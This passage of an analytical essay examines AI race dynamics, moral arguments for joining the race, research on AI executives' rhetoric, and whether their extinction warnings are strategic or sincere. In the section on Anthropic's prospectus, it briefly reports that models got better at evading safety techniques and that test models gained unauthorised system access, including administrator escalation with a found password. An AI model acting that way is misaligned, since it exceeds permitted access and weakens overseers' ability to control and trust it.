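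Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams to the race can lower the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model is crude because each team chooses only once. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in people. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The game carried no risk of a real catastrophe, so it cannot show how the head of an AI company would behave. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says from experience that competition pushes every frontier company to "underinvest in safety". Anthropic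 also cited competition when it gave up its promise to pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a possible AI catastrophe would not restrain everyone. The catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, so it cancels out when a developer compares waiting with going ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two competing states. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing removes it, so a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause out of self-interest. The disagreement is largely about whether one competitor's restraint changes the odds of catastrophe, which it does not if a rival is sure to go ahead just as dangerously.

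### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, considers a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the country would do better not to research them, but correctly says that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover notes that if this excuse works, it is hard to think of a wicked job it would not cover, since even a hired killer could say that someone else would always take the job.

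Glover nevertheless thinks the argument is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their results. He thinks the usual retort, "What if everyone did the same?", fails because a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would take the job. If every scientist in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse.

He considers side effects instead. A scientist who declines the job could do something more useful elsewhere, while the person who takes it might not have. Accepting the job makes the work somewhat more respectable to colleagues, and refusing it on principle can slightly improve the moral climate of science. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without seeming hypocritical. These effects are usually small, but Glover adds that they would be large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. They can also form "spirals", in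 which each person's choice influences the next, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

These points weigh more heavily against AI founders than against most of their employees. Altman, Amodei and Musk are well known, and their choices affect where investors put money and where graduates apply for jobs. Founders also add a new laboratory instead of filling an existing job. If Glover's scientist refuses, the laboratory hires someone else and the number of laboratories stays the same. If Anthropic's founders had not started Anthropic, someone else might have started a similar company, but that was not certain.

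An engineer who joins an existing company is closer to the scientist. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an OpenAI researcher who believes that OpenAI would destroy the world without their help, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. On that view, the researcher loses nothing by taking the salary. Bengio now urges safety-minded employees to leave. Glover's side effects are a reason to take that advice seriously, because a resignation frees a well-informed person to warn others, even though it may not slow the company much.

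Glover also rejects the idea that a very small harm is no harm. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. Their consciences trouble them, so when they return, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm to all the villagers. Likewise, a developer that speeds up the race very slightly cannot count its share of d as zero.

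The founders' argument does have an advantage over the scientist's excuse, because a careful founder claims that joining would make things better, while the scientist claims only that refusing would make no difference. Glover would take the founder's claim seriously, since he has little patience with people who keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. He would not condemn a founder merely for taking part in something dangerous. If joining really lowers the risk, staying out to keep a clear conscience is self-indulgent.

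### How race talk can start a race

The argument's first premise, that somebody will soon build very powerful AI regardless, is partly a prediction about what other people will do, and hearing it may influence them. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. An actual race encourages developers to neglect safety and could raise the risk of conflict. Talk of a race can help cause these dangers, because a government that hears its rival is racing has a reason to race too.

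In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) show how much the decision to race depends on what rivals expect of each other. They imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that puts its own survival first will build. But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do.

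Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma". They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Each state does best by copying the other. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and mutual restraint would collapse. With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. If talk destroys this modest level of trust, racing becomes the sensible choice for both.

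The racing payoffs are low because, in their view, the reasons to race are also reasons to fear racing. A superintelligence is worth racing for if it would overpower every other country's army. But rivals might then go to war to stop it, and losing control of it would be disastrous for its makers. It would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would make it harder to control. They note that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority", and argue that this gives China good reason to feel threatened by an American project.

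The conclusion depends on both governments seeing these dangers. A government that thinks superintelligence is easy to control would rate the reward for racing alone much higher than 2. Companies may also have different incentives from states, because a company that races alone can earn enormous profits before anything goes wrong.

Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That looks doubtful now that companies sell their frontier models to the public and use the same models to help build the next ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

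Rendall and colleagues think the race story has already taken hold in Washington, where a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. They warn the United States against provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. *Against the new space race* objects that such rhetoric treats AI as a contest with only one winner and presses governments to regulate less.

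It is hard to say how much of the race the rhetoric has caused. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in 2018 that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its ambitions and competition for scarce researchers. American companies would have competed with each other even if nobody had mentioned China. But anyone who helps convince the American and Chinese governments that a race is unavoidable cannot then treat the race as unrelated to what they said.

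### What the simple condition leaves out

Defenders of Anthropic would say that the inequality ignores the company's effect on its rivals. If joining also makes the rivals safer by *g* points, the condition becomes

p × (r_rival − r_us) + (1 − p) × g > d

In the earlier example with *d* at 4 points, joining raised the risk. If rivals copy enough of the new company's practices to become 2 points safer, that lowers the risk by another 1.4 points. The total reduction is then 4.4 points, which is more than *d*, so joining is worthwhile. A company that will probably lose the race can still do good by influencing its rivals, and the safety policies that competitors and legislators copied from Anthropic are some evidence of this. But *g* should include only safety improvements that would not have happened without the company. Governments, universities and independent testers can also develop safety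 practices, without adding a competitor. If rivals copy a newcomer's speed as well as its safeguards, *g* may be negative.

A much worse rival also changes the answer. If r_rival is 60% instead of 20%, a 30% chance of taking its place saves 15 points, which outweighs a d of 4. The argument for joining is therefore more convincing when the rival is a reckless developer, or a government that would use AI for repression, than when it is another American laboratory with similar methods and former colleagues on its staff.

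One more company may hardly matter when the race is already so fast, as some people argue, but a newcomer to a crowded field is also less likely to win. The harm from joining and the expected benefit, the two sides of the inequality, therefore both shrink.

Whether a company should have joined the race is a separate question from whether it should now quit. Once rivals have sped up, they may not slow down when one competitor leaves, so quitting could give up the safety advantage without undoing the speed-up. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which a careful leader pauses and a competitor that is behind takes the opportunity to keep racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies. When they are equally advanced, both pause if their AI is only a little beyond what safety research can handle, but race if it is far beyond. If that is right, a careful company that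 wants everyone to stop is more likely to succeed if it tries early.

### Who gave the safer builder permission

Even if a founder's company makes the world much safer, the founder may still have no right to impose the remaining risk on everyone else or to hold the power that comes with success.

Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, though the driver at least asks the passengers. He wants developers to get democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He does not think they could get individual consent, as doctors do from patients, because no large project could go ahead if all eight billion people had a veto. Hardly any technology has met the democratic standard, but it is also rare for an inventor to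 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, as Amodei did in 2023. By comparison, bridge engineers generally aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

A developer can be safer than its rivals and still take more risk than is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, the total chance of extinction passes 50% after 35 releases.

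Katzke and Futerman point out that winning the race brings a different problem, because a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people at a company or in a security agency. A race makes this worse, because the winners have to work quickly and in secret, without public debate. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country that races to save democracy undermines its own authority to hold such power.

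A founder can answer that rivals have no mandate either, and that waiting for one would leave AI development to people who do not care about having one. This argument may justify acting without permission in an emergency, but not keeping the power afterwards. A sincere founder should want outsiders to be able to overrule the company, and should help make that possible while they still can. Amodei's request for a law that lets the government block training meets this standard, but the special share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the vote does not.

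The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors, rather than developers, estimate r_us. The assessors would have the same access as employees and would estimate each company's risk, and the law would set a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group admits that this limit is enormously higher than those for aircraft, and that the scheme would need competent assessors and a government that did not abuse it. But the scheme would let elected lawmakers decide how much risk to allow, instead of leaving that decision to the companies.

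Developers have little public support so far. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, commissioned the polling, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. Even if American voters approved, most of the people at risk would have had no vote because they live in other countries.

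## What research has measured: texts, audiences and money

The strategic reading assumes that claims of existential stakes make voters defer to the companies, draw attention away from present harms, or lead investors to pay more. Researchers have analysed what executives write and tested news headlines about AI on thousands of people. There is less evidence about investors, and it consists mostly of valuations that rose while the warnings continued.

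### Two essays on the benefits of AI

In the autumn of 2024 Altman and Amodei each published an essay about the good that AI could do. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about 1,000 words and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about 10,000. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared them closely and found the same four persuasive moves in both:

- **Disclaiming the role of prophet while playing it.** Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts doubled lifespans, cures for most mental illness and a lasting victory for liberal democracy.
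- **Making AI seem inevitable.** Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".
- **Admitting problems without changing the forecast.** Altman concedes that AI will change jobs, but compares today's workers to lamplighters, whose trade nobody misses. Amodei lists five things that limit how fast intelligence can speed up progress, then says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten.
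- **Making the company seem necessary without promoting it.** Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, but he describes a future that a company like Anthropic would have to build.

Barkett argues that two competitors with such different styles had good reason to present different visions. They presented similar ones, probably at least partly because of the position their companies occupy and not only because of public relations. On this view, such an essay also helps create the role of steward of humanity's future, which its author then appears to hold naturally. Corporate disclosure rules would do little to change that.

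Two essays are a narrow basis for this conclusion, especially since Barkett chose them for being alike. Any essay about a good future will predict good things. Barkett admits that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and that no comparable company writes differently. The first move, disclaiming prophecy, is also clear only in Amodei's essay. In the sentence Barkett cites as evidence for Altman, Altman admits a risk, that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but does not disclaim prophecy.

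Close reading can show how a writer tries to persuade readers, but not whether they are persuaded, and Barkett makes no claim about that. Both essays are also mainly about benefits, so the comparison leaves out how the same men write about extinction.

### Fourteen texts scored for faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used a scoring system to examine a larger collection of texts for the "techno-supremacy doctrine", an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with great power over AI, including company heads and venture capitalists, and analysed two texts each by the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to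 2025.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or contradicting the doctrine, counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. If *P* is a text's total for the doctrine and *A* its total against, the two scores are:

adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by (*P* + *A*)

In a 2,000-word text, six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, each with a weight of 2, add 6 points to *P*. A text with a *P* of 10 and an *A* of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one-third. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided, and one-half means the two sides are equal.

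The average text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. *The Intelligence Age* and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* strongly favoured it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were the most critical. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then defended technology, often by proposing a technical solution. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks.

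Five of the seven authors favoured the doctrine more in their later text. Pichai was slightly critical in 2020 and strongly in favour in 2025, and Altman became much more one-sided between July and September 2024. Suleyman's later text favoured it less. But two texts per person cannot establish a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that the occasion and audience may explain the differences. Amodei's two texts, for example, are a speech about a safety policy at a government summit on AI safety and an essay about AI's benefits.

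The scoring system also has a weakness when applied to claims of existential stakes, because it counts a technical solution to a risk as support for the doctrine, with the higher weight of 2. An executive who asks for more research on keeping AI under control therefore scores as more devoted to technology, although someone who sincerely feared extinction would want that research too. Musk and Hassabis are missing because neither had published a long enough text of the right kind.

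Barkett and Pérez-Urbina disagree about Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Pérez-Urbina classes it as "Benign Techno-Optimism", in which real counterarguments and non-technical remedies temper the hope, and puts Altman's essay near the opposite extreme. Barkett thinks the two essays share a structure and that Amodei's caveats make his more persuasive. Barkett judges a caveat by whether it narrows later claims. That test is reasonable, but a reader who applies it strictly will find few sincere caveats in any optimistic essay. Pérez-Urbina partly concedes Barkett's point by suggesting that the benign version could be a subtler way to keep the industry in charge.

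### "Safety", "risk" and "ethics" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, followed one company's vocabulary over almost ten years. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, and counted words related to ethics and safety. These are some of their totals for the website:

| Year | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Ethics" and related words |
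|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics. The article that mentioned it most often announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics". OpenAI's researchers used the word more in academic publications, particularly in some they wrote with people outside the company.

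Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which gives technical staff more authority and leaves out social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They also call this "ethics washing". The charge is odd because the term usually describes a company that talks about ethics to improve its reputation, and OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics".

Word counts can also mislead. Mentions of "policy" on OpenAI's website jumped to 143 in 2017 because the word is also a reinforcement learning term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this, but "safety" is ambiguous too, since it can refer to protecting children, blocking hackers or preventing human extinction. Their figures are also totals, not shares of everything OpenAI wrote, so part of the increase may mean that OpenAI published more. The counts therefore cannot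 show whether OpenAI began to talk more about existential stakes.

A broader study suggests that executives joined a debate that was already widespread. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that whether to speed AI up or slow it down was one of the main debates well before the 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI development. They built their account from the data rather than testing a hypothesis, so the study doesn't show how far company leaders shaped the debate.

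### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Critics such as Kayser-Bril say that talk of extinction makes the harms AI already causes look small. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

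One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another read five about AI's benefits. The remaining participants read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would respond to the content and not the writing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

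The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In February, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms.

The best support for the distraction argument comes from the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction but could not rule out a small effect, so their title is slightly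 too strong.

These experiments also measured what people think after reading a few headlines once, not after years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. This matters because Kayser-Bril's main example was the president of the European Commission. A legislature has limited time and may have to choose between addressing extinction and discrimination, even though voters can worry about both at once.

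### Trust, regulation and willingness to use AI

Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning. A warning from the head of an AI company might seem better informed than a newspaper's, or more self-serving, so it might raise or lower people's trust in the company. In May they also asked about support for AI policies and about how powerful AI seemed. The question about AI's power is directly relevant to criti-hype, but their article focuses on the ratings of risks and benefits.

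Surveys of opinion on regulation mostly show correlations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses 14,239 observations to relate public preferences to perceived risk, trust in technology companies and political outlook. A link between perceived risk and support for regulation would not show that warnings changed anyone's mind, because people who already distrust large companies may both see more danger in AI and want stricter laws.

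*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two earlier polls that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. The polls show broad agreement with the companies' warning, but they do not show whether the warning caused that agreement or whether people who agree would give the companies what they ask for.

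Little direct evidence shows whether fear makes people want to use AI. Serazio thinks extinction warnings help to sell it, though he also calls the technology "deeply unpopular". He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Advertisers have shown people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If extinction warnings sold AI to ordinary customers, we might expect companies to mention extinction in their advertisements. The warnings could still impress investors and large business customers, whom companies reach in other ways.

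### Valuations and revenue

Anthropic sought a valuation of $4.1 billion while raising money in April 2023. By June 2026, a reported $65 billion funding round had raised its valuation to about $965 billion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO*. On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially filed a draft plan to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced a similar filing a week later. OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026).

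Amodei warned about AI throughout those years, but Anthropic's sales also grew rapidly. Its revenue was about $7 billion a year in October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost ten times the earlier rate. That was 45% more than in the previous quarter, yet he considered the growth disappointing, and the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Investors evidently watched revenue closely, and its growth could explain much of the increase in Anthropic's value even if the warnings had no effect.

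The timing of particular rounds is weak evidence too. Anthropic raised $30 billion soon after Amodei's January essay, but investors probably began negotiating a deal of that size before it appeared. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, less than a year after Altman said little about safety in his Senate testimony, so a company can apparently raise huge sums without dwelling on the danger.

Still, a sincere belief in extinction risk can make an investor more eager to buy. Suppose an investor thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise Anthropic will be worth twice as much as previously expected. If everyone dies, money in the bank is worthless too, so the investor has reason to consider only the futures where people survive, and in those the shares now look better. Expecting a smaller disaster has the opposite effect, because a lawsuit or a government ban would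 hurt Anthropic but leave the investor's other savings intact.

### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own staff shared this concern. It also described dangers that could hurt shareholders well short of extinction:

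- **Unreliable research.** Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could corrupt that work or the training of later models.
- **Weaker oversight.** Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well their aims match its own.
- **Lack of insurance.** A catastrophic accident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover. Reactor companies took the same problem to Congress in the 1950s.
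- **Intrusions.** Four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and then reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The last item comes from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, who called the company's risk disclosures the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mills reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Quantinuum's count shows that length is a poor measure of alarm. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business matters, such as its commitments to spend about $750 billion on computing, some of which it must pay even if customers buy less than expected.

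Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thought it treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also understood Anthropic to be telling investors that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

A prospectus is hard to use as evidence of what attracts investors, because American law requires companies to disclose important risks and shareholders can sue over a serious omission. Amodei had publicly put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave the subject out. In September, before the prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how they might word it.

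Axios had suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, but the company raised a record $81.3 billion in November. This shows that the warnings did not deter too many buyers, but it doesn't show whether they attracted any.

### Isolating the effect of a warning

None of these figures separates the effect of the warnings from the effects of revenue, new models or general enthusiasm for AI. An event study could help by measuring how far a share price moves immediately after unexpected news, then subtracting the movement of the whole market. This is much easier to do for Anthropic now that the public can trade its shares.

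An event study would work best with warnings whose timing the company did not choose, since the company could publish an essay just before good news. Coxon's resignation would have been a good example, but it came two months before the listing. Even a well-designed study could miss a gradual effect. Investors have known Amodei's views for years, so another essay might not move the price even if earlier warnings had helped to raise it.

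An experiment could test how people respond to both a company's warning and the request that accompanies it. Researchers could give voters and investors the same description of a company but vary whether the warning is about extinction, a Chinese victory or lost cures, or is left out. They could also vary whether the warning comes from the company's chief executive, a former employee or an independent scientist, and whether the request is for chips, an exemption or stricter rules. Participants would say whether they trusted the company and whether they would use its products, invest in it and grant the request.

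*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used part of this design with AI experts. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a summary by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of fears about AI's aims, and another was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. But companies need to persuade lawmakers, voters and investors more than they need to persuade experts. If a chief executive's warning made those groups want stricter rules without making them more willing to invest, it would be a poor way to advertise.

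## Strategy or conviction: what the cases show

Headline experiments and share-price data cannot show why AI leaders warn about their own products. The leaders' statements and actions between 2015 and 2026 are better evidence, although people who know this record well still interpret it in opposite ways. Most serious critics do not accuse anyone of lying, and some defenders admit that executives may exaggerate, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest.

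### Alarm as a sales pitch

Serazio begins with the financial incentives, calling AI "a giant market wager on life in the future". He reasons that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling its most powerful technologies, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could wipe out humanity. The wager also pays off only if people use AI in all of their thinking, and they will do that only if they believe it is extraordinarily good. He notes that the pause letter of March 2023 raised much the same alarm as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, and that investors spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI between the two warnings.

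The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

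The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a grim example of the kind of harm these critics have in mind. The shooter killed two relatives, five students and a teacher. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) cites press reports that people at OpenAI had worried about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The company banned the account but decided not to tell the authorities, and the shooter then planned the attack using a second account. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits. Marx complains that politicians and journalists spent September on science fiction instead. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI could have reported a dangerous user without solving any of the problems of superintelligence.

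Natasha Lennard (2026) similarly argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Polls do show opposition to data centres. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having one in their area, which is more than oppose nuclear plants.

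The timing is weak evidence, though. Public opinion had turned by March, six months before the executives spoke, and they spoke within days of a resignation they presumably had not planned. AI causes some controversy every month, so a critic could always find a present harm that a warning might be meant to distract from. Telling people that AI may kill them also seems unlikely to make them accept a data centre.

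The complaint also comes from the right. The Fox News columnist David Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, thinks the industry wants to avoid talking about social media addiction, biased algorithms and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

A danger can also make the company that creates it look indispensable, and this part of the strategic reading fits the cases best. People often ask why anyone would build something they thought had a 10% chance of killing everybody. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour answers that "[t]he risk is the justification", since the builders believe worse people will build AI if they do not. He doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon, or of Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within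 ten years above 10%. In his view, a sincere belief can still serve as an argument for giving the believers an unprecedented share of society's money.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a similar story, in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. Some critics quoted in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* think this story encourages regulators to stand aside. That was a reasonable description of Altman's testimony in 2025, but it fits the autumn of 2026 badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic were then asking for mandatory tests.

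Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, which the men themselves now seem to believe. Ball admits that Geoffrey Hinton is harder to dismiss than a junior researcher like Coxon. Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball replies that people should challenge the framing rather than the number. His point may explain why the interviewer was too stunned to question Hinton's answer, but not how Hinton arrived at it.

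Some of the industry's critics think this line of attack is a mistake. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" to treat AI as a bubble or a con and to dismiss talk of doom as advertising. They point to an AI job crisis and to visas revoked because AI tools flagged someone's speech. Those harms would remain even if AI companies oversold their products.

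### The case for conviction

Journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, found that most leaders of large technology companies play down the danger of extinction from AI. If talking about it were good for their companies, they would presumably do it a lot. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a large one who said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a murderous AI overlord "overhyped". Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Nvidia's Huang said AI was "no different than how microwaves work". His company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so denying the danger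 did not hurt its sales.

Others who denied the risk had as much to gain from AI as the people issuing warnings. They included LeCun, who worked for Meta, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. Ara reports that Huang has since called science-fiction talk "not useful" to industry, society or governments.

The most telling episode was a private meeting in 2014. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk in order to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought LeCun and other researchers along for support. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. At least one executive therefore thought that talk of extinction was bad for business, and said so without a public audience.

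A commenter on the essay in Obsolete suggested another explanation, that the companies have different market strategies. Meta gave away its models' weights and Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many customers as it can, so restrictions on dangerous AI threatened both. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, and they benefit if customers and governments think such models are too dangerous to publish. Lovely's comparison is therefore good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but alarm may still benefit the companies that raise it. Meta and Nvidia also have an interest in denying the danger, so their denials are no more trustworthy than the warnings.

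Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, point out that researchers with no corporate incentives were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before the companies existed. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against his push to scale AI before he joined OpenAI. So the founders took up a fear that already existed, and some of the people who had developed it opposed their plans.

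David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the theory that warnings about AI are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades. According to openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. But he described them as "desperate", because they think they are a few years away from building something that scares them and want someone to defuse the race.

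The idea that AI poses an existential danger predates 2023, so companies did not invent it around then as a strategy. But the idea's age does not show why a particular person adopted it, and an ambitious founder could still use it strategically.

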